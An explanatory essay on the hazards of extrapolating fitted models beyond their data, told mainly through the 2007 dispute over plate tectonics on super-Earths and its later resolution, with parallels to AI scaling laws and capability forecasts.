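# Lessons from rival planetary models for extrapolating AI capability trends

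## What does it mean to extrapolate a model beyond anything observed?

Extrapolation is the use of a model or fitted curve outside the range of the data that support it. Planetary scientists extrapolate when they model the interiors of rocky planets several times heavier than Earth, since the Solar System has no such planet and telescopes can't observe the interiors of those elsewhere. AI researchers extrapolate when they use measurements of existing systems to predict what systems with a hundred or a thousand times the computing power will do. Careful modeling has produced conflicting answers in both fields, but planetary scientists have had longer to resolve their disagreements. Two studies in 2007 reached conflicting conclusions about whether large rocky planets have moving plates as Earth does, and later researchers traced much of the conflict to the models' assumptions. That history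 is relevant to AI forecasting, where predictions also differ widely and people have to act before they can test them.

### Inside and outside the data

Interpolation, the counterpart of extrapolation, means estimating a value between observations. Suppose a physicist measures how far a spring stretches under loads of 1, 2, 4 and 5 kilograms, and draws a straight line through the results. Using the line to estimate the stretch at 3 kilograms is interpolation, while using it at 50 kilograms, where the spring may have straightened into a wire, is extrapolation. Both estimates use the same line, but the one at 3 kilograms has measurements on either side that could reveal a bad fit.

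*Identifying and characterizing extrapolation in multivariate response data* (2019) describes the same problem in ecology, where a straight line can fit a limited range of data well and still fail at more extreme values. Extrapolation is harder to notice with several inputs, because a new combination of values can fall outside the data even when each value is within its observed range. For example, an astronomer who has studied only small hot planets and large cold ones has no data on large hot ones.

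Engineers often judge a model by comparing its output with experiments. This is necessary, but Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues (2014) point out in *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities* that agreement shows only that the model can predict the quantities people observed, under the conditions in which they observed them. The quantity that matters for a decision generally can't be observed beforehand, "since otherwise no prediction would be needed". They argue that a particular prediction can be valid, but that it makes no sense to call a model valid in general. For example, engineers rely on Newtonian mechanics every day, even though it is strictly false, because its errors are negligible for the things they build.

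### Mechanisms and fitted curves

A mechanistic model starts from causes. To model the interior of a planet, a geophysicist writes down equations for how heat, mass and momentum move through rock, and a computer solves them. To make a fitted curve, an analyst picks a formula and adjusts its parameters until the curve passes close to the data points, without needing to know why the points lie where they do.

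Oliver and colleagues hold that mechanism can justify extrapolation. A physical model usually combines highly reliable theory, such as the conservation of energy, with less reliable "embedded models", such as a formula for how a particular material deforms. The theory justifies the extrapolation as long as nobody uses an embedded model outside the range in which people have calibrated and tested it. This is often feasible. For example, an engineer can design a bridge longer than any in existence using steel that bears only stresses already studied in the laboratory.

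The condition is harder to meet for super-Earths, planets of roughly one to ten Earth masses, taken here to be rocky. Viscosity, the resistance of rock to flowing, generally increases with pressure, but Ballmer and Noack (2021), in *The Diversity of Exoplanets*, note that the minerals that form at the very high pressures inside such planets remain poorly understood. Energy is still conserved in a super-Earth, but the formula for the viscosity of its deep rock is itself an extrapolation.

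### Wrong numbers and wrong equations

Parameter uncertainty means not knowing the right numbers to put into a given model, while structural uncertainty means not knowing which equations or mechanisms the model should contain. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Infectious Disease Mechanistic Models* (2021) makes a similar distinction for epidemics. The number of days between one case and the next case it causes is a parameter, while whether the model needs to treat children and adults as separate groups is a structural question.

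Parameter uncertainty is easier to handle than structural uncertainty. A modeller runs the same model many times with different plausible numbers and looks at the spread of results. A narrow spread is reassuring only about the choice of numbers, because every run uses the same equations. *Towards a definition of climate science* states that nobody can study structural uncertainty with one model. Researchers have to compare models of similar complexity that different people have built in different ways, and also compare simple models with elaborate ones.

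Computer programs that search for equations to fit a set of data usually keep only the best one. *Know When the Equation Is Wrong* (2026) tests keeping several that fit and widening the stated margin of error wherever they disagree. In tests on 109 problems, this could make the margin contain the true value more often outside the range of the data, although the margins were wider. The method works because equations that nearly coincide within the data can diverge quickly beyond it. It doesn't help if every equation omits the same mechanism.

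### How a small error in an exponent grows

Many of the relations at issue are power laws, which have the form y = a·x^b. Multiplying x by a fixed factor always multiplies y by a fixed factor. The exponent b sets how fast y changes as x grows. For example, a cube's volume is a power law in its edge length with exponent 3, so doubling the edge multiplies the volume by eight. When both axes of a graph are logarithmic, so that each equal step multiplies the value by ten, a power law appears as a straight line with slope b, which is tempting to extend.

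Suppose an analyst's estimate of the exponent is 0.1 too high, and the estimated and true curves meet at the edge of the data. Then the prediction is off by a factor of 10^(0.1·k) at k factors of ten beyond that edge.

| Distance beyond the data | Exponent off by 0.02 | Exponent off by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5% too high | 26% too high |
| 100 times | 10% too high | 58% too high |
| 1,000 times | 15% too high | 2 times too high |
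| 1,000,000 times | 32% too high | 4 times too high |

An error of 0.1 in a power law's exponent may be undetectable in scattered data that span a single factor of ten, but it changes the prediction fourfold when the law is extrapolated another six factors of ten.

A small difference in the exponent can matter more when a planner uses the trend to estimate the input needed for a given result. If an error rate falls as x^(−0.1), halving it takes 2^(1/0.1), or 1,024, times as much x. If the exponent is really −0.09, halving it takes about 2,200 times as much, so a difference of 0.01 in the exponent more than doubles the x required.

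In *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, a technical note on the curves that relate AI performance to computing power, Zhao and Ren (2026) also describe uncertainty growing with logarithmic distance from the data. They illustrate this with a margin of error that widens along the forecast, and they note that the margin is valid only if the power law itself continues to hold.

### When a different mechanism takes over

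Falling water drops show what can happen when it does not. Air resists a falling drop in two ways. It is viscous, so it drags on the drop's surface, and it has mass, so the drop must push it aside. For fog droplets, nearly all the resistance comes from viscosity, and the falling speed grows as the square of the radius, both in theory and in measurements. A droplet with a radius of a hundredth of a millimetre falls at about 1.2 centimetres per second.

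Suppose that law also held for a raindrop with a radius of one millimetre. The radius is 100 times larger, so the speed should be 10,000 times greater, about 120 metres per second. Real drops of this size fall at between six and seven metres per second, because at larger sizes most of the drag comes from pushing air aside, and the speed grows much more slowly with radius.

A change of regime like this differs from a wrong exponent. Someone who measured fog carelessly and got an exponent of 2.1 instead of 2 would add an error of 58% over the same distance, but even with the correct exponent the prediction would be wrong by a factor of nearly twenty. More and better measurements of fog would correct the exponent but wouldn't reduce the larger error, because 2 was already correct for fog. A few measurements of larger drops would help, as would knowledge of the mechanism. A physicist who knows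 that air has mass can calculate roughly where the fog law stops holding without ever seeing rain. A still larger drop, one centimetre in radius, has no steady falling speed to predict, because the air tears it apart.

*Physics-Guided Spectral Parametric Reduced-Order Modeling for Transient Prediction of Controlled Dynamical Systems* (2026) reports that errors in simulations of machinery generally grew as the target condition moved away from the sampled ones, and that a prediction's credibility also depended on whether the same dominant patterns of behaviour persisted there. When nobody can tell in advance where those patterns will stop, the paper recommends holding back a few test points outside the sampled range and using the errors there to estimate the errors further out. This is sound advice when the fitted slope is slightly off, but it gives no warning if the system's behaviour changes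 beyond the last test point.

### Planets nobody can see into

Earth's mantle, the thick layer of rock between the crust and the metal core, is solid but flows by centimetres a year as it carries heat outward. The cold, strong shell above it averages about 100 kilometres thick and is divided into seven major plates and dozens of smaller ones, which spread apart, slide past one another, and sink back into the mantle. This is called plate tectonics, or a mobile lid. The alternative is a stagnant lid, a single rigid shell that does not take part in the mantle's flow, as on Mars, Mercury and the Moon. *Terrestrial Planet Evolution in the Stagnant-Lid Regime* (2012) suggests that a stagnant lid may be the more natural state, because the viscosity of rock depends so strongly on temperature that a planet's cold outer layer tends to become rigid. Plate tectonics is known only on Earth. It matters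 to the search for life because sinking plates return carbon to the interior, which helps keep the climate stable over millions of years.

Astronomers cannot check which kind of lid a distant planet has. They infer its radius from the starlight it blocks when it crosses its star, and its mass from the star's wobble or from small shifts in the timing of those crossings. *Fundamentals of interior modelling* (Baumeister, Miozzi and colleagues, 2025) reports that only about 100 potentially rocky planets have measurements of both, with typical uncertainties of 5–10% in radius and 10–30% in mass. Mass and radius together give an average density, but planets with very different interiors can have the same density. Baumeister and colleagues think it will likely never be possible to determine a planet's interior uniquely. *PALEOS* (2026) compares pairs of model planets that match in mass and radius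 to within measurement precision but differ by large factors in central pressure and temperature.

Even exact measurements of a rocky exoplanet's mass and radius would not settle whether it has plate tectonics. Venus has 82% of Earth's mass and 95% of its radius but no plate tectonics today. Geologists know Earth's interior mainly from earthquake waves recorded by instruments on the ground, and Byrne, Guimond and colleagues (2026), in *What the Solar System Can Teach Us About Rocky Exoplanets*, expect that spacecraft will likely never reach a planet around another star. Researchers therefore have to rely on models, and Ballmer and Noack report that modelling studies have given apparently conflicting results on how a planet's mass affects its likelihood of having plate tectonics.

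### What AI researchers extrapolate

An AI scaling law is a fitted equation that relates a model's loss (the prediction error that training reduces) to its size, training data or computing power. Over a middle range, the loss above some irreducible floor falls as a power law. Zhao and Ren stress that an exponent describes one family of models over the fitted interval; how accurate such exponents remain beyond it is an empirical question.

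An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, devised the measure for software tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimates the time horizon of GPT-4, a model from 2023, at four minutes. Since May 2026, METR has warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

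A takeoff model describes how fast AI progresses once AI does much of the research that improves AI. Better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI, and the models differ on whether this loop accelerates or slows. No one has yet observed the loop running without human researchers. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

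### The common problem

In each of these cases, somebody wants an answer about a scale at which there are no data, and reasonable models disagree about it. Most of the small planets that astronomers have found orbit close to their stars, so estimating how many Earth-sized planets have Earth-like orbits means extending a curve outward. Byrne and colleagues report that the estimates differ by a factor of nearly a hundred depending on the curve chosen. On AI, Lifland and two co-authors wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that people strongly disagree about whether the time-horizon trend will become faster than exponential as computing power and algorithms improve, and that the choice of assumption can produce "vastly different predictions". Existing data can't settle which curve is right, because the curves differ most beyond the range of the data. In 2014, Oliver and colleagues surveyed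 the methods for checking predictions of this kind and found no agreement among scientists on which were best.

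## How did two studies in 2007 reach opposite conclusions about super-Earths?

Two papers on the tectonics of super-Earths appeared within weeks of each other in late 2007. O'Neill and Lenardic (2007), in *Geological consequences of super-sized Earths*, concluded that large rocky planets are likely to have a stagnant lid, or one that moves only in occasional episodes. Valencia, O'Connell and Sasselov (2007), in *Inevitability of Plate Tectonics on Super-Earths*, concluded that such planets will have plate tectonics. The two teams agreed on the condition for plates to move but disagreed about whether a planet's larger size makes that condition easier or harder to meet.

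### When convection breaks a lid

A rocky planet's mantle loses heat mainly by convection, in which hot rock rises, cools near the surface and sinks again. This flow pulls on the rigid lid above it, and plates can move only if the resulting stress exceeds the lid's strength. Stress is force per unit area, and geophysicists measure it in megapascals (MPa). One megapascal is about ten times the air pressure at sea level.

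The yield stress is the stress at which rock stops resisting and breaks or flows. For the cold rock near a planet's surface, geophysicists usually calculate it with Byerlee's law, an empirical rule from laboratory experiments:

yield stress = C₀ + μP

Here C₀ is the cohesion, which is the rock's strength at zero pressure, μ is the coefficient of friction, and P is the pressure. Pressure matters because the weight of the overlying rock clamps faults shut. Deeper rock is hot and flows instead of breaking, so the lid is strongest around the depth where breaking gives way to flow. In *Super-Earths*, a review of the field, Haghighipour (2011) notes that both teams used Byerlee's criterion.

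Estimates of the lid's strength vary widely. *Conditions for the onset of plate tectonics on terrestrial planets and moons* (O'Neill, Jellinek and Lenardic, 2007) cites one calculation in which an Earth-like planet's lid has to be as weak as 3 MPa before convection can break it, and another in which dry olivine, the main mineral of the upper mantle, withstands about 500 MPa. Valencia and colleagues cite 1,000 to 5,000 MPa for olivine, but add that existing faults can slip at a few megapascals. With strengths this uncertain, it is easier to work out whether the ratio of stress to strength rises or falls with planet size, and both teams framed their conclusions that way.

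A high enough ratio also doesn't guarantee plate tectonics. O'Neill, Jellinek and Lenardic point out that a lid has to break for plates to form, but that a broken lid can behave in other ways. For example, Jupiter's moon Io loses most of its heat by erupting lava over its surface.

### How stress depends on convection

The vigour of convection depends on the Rayleigh number, which compares the factors that drive the flow with those that hold it back. Valencia and colleagues write it as

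Ra = αρgD⁴q / (κkη)

The numerator of the Rayleigh number contains the rock's thermal expansivity α (how much it swells when heated), its density ρ, the planet's gravity g, the depth of the mantle D and the heat flux q. The denominator contains the viscosity η and two measures of how easily heat spreads through rock without flow, κ and k. Convection begins when the Rayleigh number passes a critical value of roughly 1,000. Using a slightly different definition, O'Neill, Jellinek and Lenardic estimated the Rayleigh number at about 270 million for Earth and 47,000 for Mercury.

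Three other quantities follow from the Rayleigh number, where "~" means "is proportional to":

- The thickness of the plate is δ ~ D(Ra/Ra_c)^(−1/4), where Ra_c is the critical value. The plate is the cold boundary layer at the top of the convecting rock, and vigorous convection keeps it thin by bringing hot rock closer to the surface.
- The speed of the flow is u ~ (κ/D)Ra^(1/2).
- The shear stress, which is the drag of the flow along the underside of the plate, is τ ~ ηu/D.

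A hotter mantle flows faster, which increases its drag on the plates above, but it is also less viscous, which reduces that drag. The net effect depends on whether the speed or the viscosity changes more.

Shear stress acts along the whole base of a plate, and the plate has to carry the accumulated force through its much smaller cross-section. If the plate has length L, balancing the two forces gives the normal stress, the horizontal push or pull within the plate that can make it fail:

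σ = τL/δ

Valencia and colleagues give Earth's plates a length of 1,800 kilometres and a thickness of 43 kilometres, making them about 42 times as long as they are thick. At that ratio, a shear stress of only 0.3 MPa produces a normal stress of about 10 MPa (nearly 13 with the rounded inputs). Geologists usually give a greater thickness for Earth's lithosphere, but 43 kilometres is an average over a plate's life, and Valencia and colleagues assume that plates about to sink are twice as thick.

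### Valencia, O'Connell and Sasselov's calculation

The Harvard team began with models of the internal structure of planets between one and ten Earth masses. In these models, mantle density grows with planetary mass M as M^0.20, gravity as M^0.5 and mantle depth as M^0.28. The team assumed that a planet's total heat output is proportional to its mass, because a planet twice as heavy with the same composition contains twice as much radioactive material. They also assumed that the heavier planet loses twice as much heat left over from its formation.

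A reader can check their reasoning by hand in the simpler of their two cases, where viscosity is the same on every planet. Surface area grows as about M^0.54, so the heat flux through each square metre grows as M^0.46. The exponents in the Rayleigh number add up to 0.20 + 0.5 + 4 × 0.28 + 0.46, or 2.28. The exponent for plate thickness is then 0.28 − 2.28/4, or −0.29, the value they report.

In their more realistic case, viscosity falls as the thirtieth power of temperature. The exponents and Earth values in the table are theirs, and the last column is each Earth value multiplied by ten raised to its exponent.

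| Quantity | Exponent in mass | Earth | Ten Earth masses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate thickness (δ) | −0.45 | 43 km | 15 km |
| Plate velocity (u) | 1.19 | 3 cm a year | 46 cm a year |
| Shear stress (τ) | 0.27 | 0.3 MPa | 0.56 MPa |
| Plate length (L) | 0.28 | 1,800 km | 3,400 km |
| Normal stress (σ) | 1.00 | 10 MPa | 100 MPa |

The exponents are consistent with the force balance. Multiplying quantities adds their exponents and dividing subtracts them, so σ = τL/δ should have an exponent of 0.27 + 0.28 − (−0.45) = 1.00. The thinner plate contributes the most to the tenfold rise in normal stress, a factor of 2.8, while the higher shear stress and the longer plate contribute a factor of 1.9 each.

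In this model, the rock at the base of the plate is at most 5% hotter on a super-Earth than on Earth, which surprised Valencia and colleagues. They attributed the small difference to a feedback in which a warmer mantle becomes less viscous, convects faster, and loses the extra heat. Viscosity is so sensitive to temperature that the fitted exponents still imply it falls by a factor of about four at ten Earth masses. But the flow becomes 15 times faster, so the shear stress still rises.

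The exponent of −1/4 in the formula for plate thickness is an assumption. Conrad and Hager had suggested in 1999 that thick, strong plates may use more energy bending as they sink than the mantle uses flowing, in which case the exponent would be close to zero. Valencia and colleagues ruled this out for super-Earths because their plates are thin, and added that other values would not change the qualitative result. However, they had used −1/4 to calculate that the plates are thin, so their argument shows only that the assumption is consistent with its own consequences. With an exponent of zero, plate thickness would grow in proportion to the depth of the mantle, and the plate on a planet of ten Earth masses would be about 82 kilometres thick instead of 15.

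They also considered whether a broken plate would sink. On Earth, the top 7 kilometres of an oceanic plate are basalt crust, which is relatively buoyant, while the colder rock below is dense. They calculated that a plate is denser than the mantle beneath it if crust makes up no more than 13% of its thickness when it reaches the place where it sinks. Stronger gravity confines melting to shallower depths, which produces less crust, so they found that plates on super-Earths stay under this limit despite being thin. They weren't sure that this condition matters, since some detailed models of Earth's plates don't meet it.

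### Less heat and no water

The calculation depends on how much heat a planet produces. Some of that heat comes from potassium, which is volatile, so planets may end up with different amounts of it. Valencia and colleagues therefore tested a pessimistic case with a third of the usual heat flow and no heat left over from formation. In this case, the plate on a planet of one Earth mass was 88 kilometres thick, about twice as thick as before. The available stress was only 1 to 6 MPa, compared with about 10 MPa on Earth. They judged that subduction, the sinking of one plate beneath another, would be difficult on such planets, though it might still be possible on the heaviest ones if water-bearing minerals weakened the plates. They wrote that plate tectonics would cease on a planet of any given mass if its heat flow fell below a certain level, but they expected most of the super-Earths astronomers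 were about to find to be above that level.

Valencia and colleagues' boldest claim was that super-Earths will have plate tectonics even if they are dry. Many geologists think that water helps explain why Earth has moving plates and Venus doesn't, because water weakens rock and lubricates faults. Valencia and colleagues estimated that water reduces the yield stress by about half. In their model, normal stress is proportional to a planet's mass, so a dry planet of two Earth masses would be about as likely to have plates as a wet Earth.

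This equivalence depends on how strongly water weakens faults. O'Neill, Jellinek and Lenardic used a friction coefficient of 0.6 for dry planets and 0.15 for planets with liquid water on the surface, a fourfold difference. With that figure, by the same reasoning, a dry planet would need four Earth masses. The reasoning also requires the strength of rock in the plate to stay the same as mass increases, which is one of the points on which O'Neill and Lenardic reached a different answer.

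Even 100 MPa is far below the 1,000 to 5,000 MPa that Valencia and colleagues give as the strength of intact olivine, so their model does not directly show that a super-Earth's plate would break. They argue instead that because Earth has plate tectonics, super-Earths should have it too, since their stresses are greater and their plates thinner. This argument is reasonable if whatever weakens Earth's plates is also present on super-Earths, or if the extra stress makes up for its absence.

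### O'Neill and Lenardic's simulations

O'Neill and Lenardic used numerical simulations of convection, which divide the mantle into a grid and solve the equations for momentum and energy in each cell, step by step through time. The simulations calculate speeds, temperatures and stresses directly, so the modeller doesn't have to assume a formula that links them to the Rayleigh number, but must still choose how to heat the mantle and how strong to make the lid.

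According to Haghighipour, they adapted a model that Moresi and Solomatov had published in 1998 to reproduce plate tectonics on Earth. Moresi and Solomatov's simulations treat rock as a very viscous fluid until the stress on it reaches the yield stress. The program then lowers the rock's effective viscosity, and the planet's rigid outer lid gives way. Depending on how the lid's strength compares with the convective stress, the lid is permanently mobile, permanently stagnant, or episodic. In the episodic regime, it stays still for a long time, founders in a short burst of subduction, and then re-forms. O'Neill, Jellinek and Lenardic suggest that Venus may be in the episodic regime.

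The simulated planets got heat from radioactive decay within the mantle and from the core below. Haghighipour reports that the proportions of the two differed from planet to planet. Weller and Lenardic (2016), in *The energetics and convective vigor of mixed-mode heating*, add that the temperature at the base of the mantle was fixed.

In these simulations, increasing a planet's radius lowered the ratio of driving stress to resisting stress. O'Neill and Lenardic then added the stronger gravity of a larger planet, which raises both stresses. Cold rock sinks with more force, which increases the driving stress, but the rock above a fault also weighs more and clamps the fault more tightly. The second effect was larger, so the ratio still fell. They concluded that super-sized Earths are likely to be in an episodic or stagnant-lid regime.

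O'Neill and Lenardic found the opposite trend in driving stress from Valencia and colleagues. *Geodynamics and Rate of Volcanism on Massive Earth-like Planets* (2008), an early attempt to model volcanoes on such planets, summarizes O'Neill and Lenardic's finding as a steep fall in the stress from convection as planetary mass increases. In that case, subduction might never begin, because the stress might never reach the yield stress of an old, cold plate.

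### Why the Solar System could not decide between them

Both groups could account for the planets already known. Valencia and colleagues' scaling implies that bodies smaller than Earth have thicker plates and weaker stresses, which they noted helps explain why Mars, Mercury and the Moon have no plate tectonics. They placed Venus in a transitional zone, where a lack of water could be enough to keep the lid from breaking.

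O'Neill, Jellinek and Lenardic reached much the same conclusions with their own simulations, set up differently from those for super-Earths. They expected Earth to have been capable of plate tectonics throughout its history, and the Moon and Mercury to have always been stagnant. They thought Mars might have had a mobile lid early on, when it had surface water. They placed Venus on the boundary between regimes and gave its lack of surface water as the main difference from Earth.

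The two groups broadly agreed about five bodies, all with Earth's mass or less. Both found that, from Mercury up to Earth, larger bodies are more likely to have moving plates. Valencia and colleagues found that this trend continues beyond Earth's mass, while O'Neill and Lenardic found that it reverses. No planet in the Solar System could be used to test which group was right.

### Where the two accounts part

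Valencia and colleagues thought stronger gravity would not lock the faults because, in their model, heavier planets have thinner plates. The pressure at the base of a plate depends on its weight, and they found that this pressure is roughly the same on all super-Earths.

A simple calculation, which neither team carried out in this form, illustrates how much depends on whether plates thin as planetary mass (M) increases. It assumes that plate density is the same on every planet and that surface gravity grows as M^0.5. The pressure at the base of a plate is its density times gravity times its thickness. If the plate thins as M^(−0.45), the pressure grows only as M^0.05 and is 12% higher than Earth's at ten Earth masses. If the plate keeps Earth's thickness, the pressure grows as M^0.5 and is 3.2 times Earth's at the same mass.

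Plate thickness also affects the normal stress, since σ = τL/δ. Both columns of the table below use the increases in shear stress and plate length that Valencia and colleagues calculated, and they differ only in whether the plate thins. Values are for a planet of ten Earth masses, expressed as multiples of Earth's.

| | Plate thins as M^(−0.45) | Plate keeps Earth's thickness |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure at the base | 1.1 | 3.2 |
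| Normal stress | 10 | 3.5 |
| Normal stress divided by pressure | 8.9 | 1.1 |

The last row compares the ratio of stress to fault strength with Earth's, assuming that fault strength is proportional to pressure. A higher ratio favours plate tectonics. The ratio is about nine times Earth's if the plate thins, but almost the same as Earth's if it doesn't. Nearly all the advantage that Valencia and colleagues found for large planets therefore comes from thinning, which concentrates the mantle's drag into a smaller cross-section and offsets the effect of gravity on the faults.

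Stronger faults can't explain the whole disagreement. Even if the plate doesn't thin, the ratio in the table does not fall below Earth's. It did fall in O'Neill and Lenardic's simulations, which requires the convective stress to shrink or to grow more slowly than Valencia and colleagues calculated. The two studies must therefore have differed about the forces that drive the plates as well as those that resist them.

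Valencia and O'Connell, two of the Harvard team, soon replied with *Convection scaling and subduction on Earth and super-Earths* (2009). They agreed that faults are stronger on more massive planets, whether wet or dry, but calculated that convective stress increases even more. This narrowed the dispute to convective stress, and Weller and Lenardic later attributed the contradiction to how each study had modeled the heating of the mantle.

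### How confident each team was

Valencia and colleagues put "inevitability" in their title. Their abstract states that super-Earths "will also have plate tectonics", and their summary that favourable conditions "will inevitably lead to plate tectonics". The last section is more cautious, and concludes that massive super-Earths "will very likely exhibit" it. In *['Super Earths' Will Have Plate Tectonics, Scientists Predict]*

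In a 21 November news report (Phys.org, 2007), Valencia said the work "strongly suggests" plate tectonics on super-Earths, even those without water. The report did not mention O'Neill and Lenardic's opposite result, which had appeared five weeks earlier.

O'Neill and Lenardic were more guarded. They described super-sized Earths as "likely to be in an episodic or stagnant lid regime" and warned that the evolution of large rocky planets is more complex than people often assume. They called their result robust, but only in the sense that it held when they added stronger gravity.

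Neither "inevitable" nor "likely" came from a calculated probability. Valencia and colleagues varied the heat supply and the treatment of viscosity, and the trend with mass held under both changes, which is evidence that it did not depend on those two choices. But every version used the same formulas for boundary layers and the same balance of forces, so the structural uncertainty remained. Someone who read only their paper would have had little reason to expect that a simulation could give the opposite answer.

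Valencia and colleagues proposed an indirect way to look for evidence about plate tectonics. Sinking plates bury carbon, so they suggested that an unusually high level of carbon dioxide in a planet's atmosphere would be evidence against plate tectonics. They hoped that future space telescopes could measure it.

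## Which assumptions decided the answer?

Telescopes could not show which of the 2007 teams was right, but other researchers could investigate why they disagreed by using sensitivity analysis, which means varying a model's assumptions to see which ones change its answer. Over the next decade, they traced much of the contradiction to a few assumptions about how a planet's heat affects the stress on its plates.

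### Heating from within and from below

Van Heck and Tackley (2011), in *Plate tectonics on super-Earths*, ran new simulations and compared them with the kind of formulas Valencia and colleagues had used. Their planets were enlarged copies of Earth, with the same rock properties, core proportions, rate of internal heating, and temperature difference between the top and bottom of the mantle.

Van Heck and Tackley tested the two extremes of mantle heating. With only internal heating, plates were equally likely on rocky planets of any size. With heating only from below, plates became likelier as size increased. The simulations agreed with the formulas in both cases, so the 2007 contradiction probably did not arise just because one team simulated convection and the other used formulas.

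Rock in a heavier planet is more compressed and therefore denser. When van Heck and Tackley adjusted the formulas for this, larger planets became more likely to have plate tectonics under both kinds of heating.

None of these cases reproduced O'Neill and Lenardic's finding that larger planets are less likely to have plates. *Mantle Dynamics in Super-Earths* (Tackley, Ammann and colleagues, 2012) reports that van Heck and Tackley suspected a problem of units. Convection programs often work with pure numbers instead of metres and pascals. To convert a program's yield stress into pascals, a modeller multiplies it by ηκ/D², where η is the viscosity, κ the thermal diffusivity and D the depth of the mantle. A modeller who doubles D but leaves the program's yield stress unchanged accidentally makes the rock four times weaker. Most of the other pure numbers also depend on D, and van Heck and Tackley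 thought that O'Neill and Lenardic might not have adjusted all of them consistently.

Van Heck and Tackley left out the effects of pressure on viscosity, thermal expansion and conductivity, and warned that these effects might act in the opposite direction. They also thought that other factors, such as surface water, probably matter more than size, at least in the simplest case.

### How X depends on temperature

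Heavier planets are generally hotter inside. *The tectonic mode of rocky planets, Part 1* (Stamenković and Breuer, 2014) concluded that how plates respond to a planet's mass depends mainly on how they respond to its interior temperature. Plate tectonics therefore tends to be more likely on large planets in models where heat helps plates break, and on small planets in models where heat hinders breaking. *Emerging Possibilities and Insuperable Limitations of Exogeophysics* (Stamenković and Seager, 2016) applied the same approach to planets with a wide range of compositions.

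They start with the failure function, X, which is the driving stress divided by the yield stress. Plates can move only if X is greater than 1. X depends on three exponents that describe how convection responds to the Rayleigh number, Ra. Nobody knows the exponents exactly, but simulations and theory limit them to the ranges in the table.

| Exponent | What it describes | Relation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
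| β | Plate thickness (δ), and so heat loss | δ ~ D·Ra^(−β) | 1/5 to 1/3 |
| γ | Speed of the flow (u) | u ~ (κ/D)·Ra^γ | 2/5 to 2/3 |
| ε | Plate length (L) | L ~ D·Ra^(−ε) | 0 to 1/6 |

The Rayleigh number here depends on the temperature difference ΔT that drives convection, instead of the heat flux that Valencia and colleagues used:

Ra = αρgD³ΔT / (κη)

Suppose that the shear stress on the base of a plate, called basal shear, is what breaks it. It is proportional to ηu/D, and so to ηRa^γ/D². The yield stress is proportional to the weight of the plate, and so to gD·Ra^(−β). Dividing one by the other gives

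X ∝ ηRa^(β+γ) / (gD³)

The alternative is that plates break under normal stress, which is the shear stress times L/δ. This multiplies X by a further Ra^(β−ε). Stamenković and Seager write the total exponent of Ra as χ (the Greek letter chi):

- For basal shear, χ = β + γ.
- For normal stress, χ = 2β + γ − ε.

Substituting the definition of Ra, and leaving out density and other properties of the rock, gives

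X ∝ ΔT^χ · η^(1−χ) · (gD³)^(χ−1)

A hotter mantle has a larger ΔT, which raises X, and a much lower viscosity. If χ is less than 1, lower viscosity reduces X because the mantle's grip on the plate weakens more than its flow speeds up. If χ is greater than 1, lower viscosity increases X because the faster flow and thinner plate outweigh the weaker grip.

The two effects of temperature cancel at a critical value:

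χ_crit = 1 / (1 + R_g·T² / (E*·ΔT))

Here T is the interior temperature in kelvins, R_g is the gas constant, and E* is the activation energy, which sets how sharply viscosity falls as rock warms. For Earth, Stamenković and Seager use an activation energy of 300 kilojoules per mole and a surface temperature of 288 K. With an interior temperature of 1,600 K, these values give a χ_crit of about 0.95. The formula applies to a planet that already has moving plates. For a planet with a stagnant lid, the critical value has to be calculated numerically.

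The next table uses the same values to show the effect of warming the interior from 1,600 to 1,700 K. Viscosity falls by a factor of 3.8 in every row, and the rows differ only in the exponents and the kind of stress.

| Stress that breaks the plate | β | γ | ε | χ | Change in X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basal shear | 1/5 | 2/5 | – | 0.60 | 39% lower |
| Basal shear | 1/4 | 1/2 | – | 0.75 | 24% lower |
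| Basal shear | 1/3 | 2/3 | – | 1.00 | 8% higher |
| Normal stress | 1/5 | 2/5 | 0 | 0.80 | 19% lower |
| Normal stress | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 | 1.00 | 8% higher |
| Normal stress | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1.33 | 72% higher |

Size also affects X directly, through the factor (gD³)^(χ−1). Given the gravity and mantle depth that Valencia and colleagues calculated, gD³ on a planet of ten Earth masses is about 22 times Earth's. If χ is 0.60, this factor cuts X to 29% of its value on Earth, and if χ is 1.33, it multiplies X by 2.8. The direct effect of size therefore changes sign at almost the same value of χ as the effect of temperature.

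This factor matches what van Heck and Tackley found, if normal stress breaks the plates and interior temperature does not change with size. For the simplest kind of convection, theory gives β = 1/4 with internal heating and β = 1/3 with heating from below. In the table, these correspond to χ = 1.00, where size has no direct effect, and χ = 1.33, where larger planets have the advantage.

### Two camps

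Valencia and colleagues used normal stress. Their exponents of −1/4 for plate thickness and 1/2 for speed differ from those in the table only because they defined the Rayleigh number by heat flux. Converted to the definition used here, they become β = 1/3 and γ = 2/3. Their plates lengthened in proportion to the depth of the mantle, so ε was 0. Of the combinations that Stamenković and Seager allow, this one gives the highest χ, and so the strongest advantage to large, hot planets.

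These are the values that modellers use most often, according to *The importance of temporal stress variation and dynamic disequilibrium* (Stamenković, Höink and Lenardic, 2016). The paper lists four later papers that also used normal stress as the driver in one-dimensional models, which track temperature only with depth. The results of all four agree with the pattern that normal stress produces, in which more massive planets are more likely to have plates.

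With basal shear, most of the allowed exponents put χ below the critical value, which reverses the trend. If γ is twice β, a common assumption, the trend changes direction at a β of about 0.32 for basal shear and about 0.24 for normal stress. A model with β = 1/4 can therefore give either trend, depending on which stress the modeller chooses.

In 2010, Stamenković, Noack and colleagues had already found the value 0.32 by trial. In *On the Problem of the Propensity of Plate Tectonics on Super-Earths*, they varied β in a model similar to Valencia and colleagues' and found that heavier planets had the advantage only if β exceeded 0.32. They considered such a high β unrealistic, because simulations with mixed heating give values closer to 1/4. They also pointed out that Valencia and colleagues had taken the rock's thermal expansivity and diffusivity from the upper mantle but its density from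 the whole mantle. X fell as mass increased when they used whole-mantle averages throughout, and hardly changed when they used upper-mantle values throughout.

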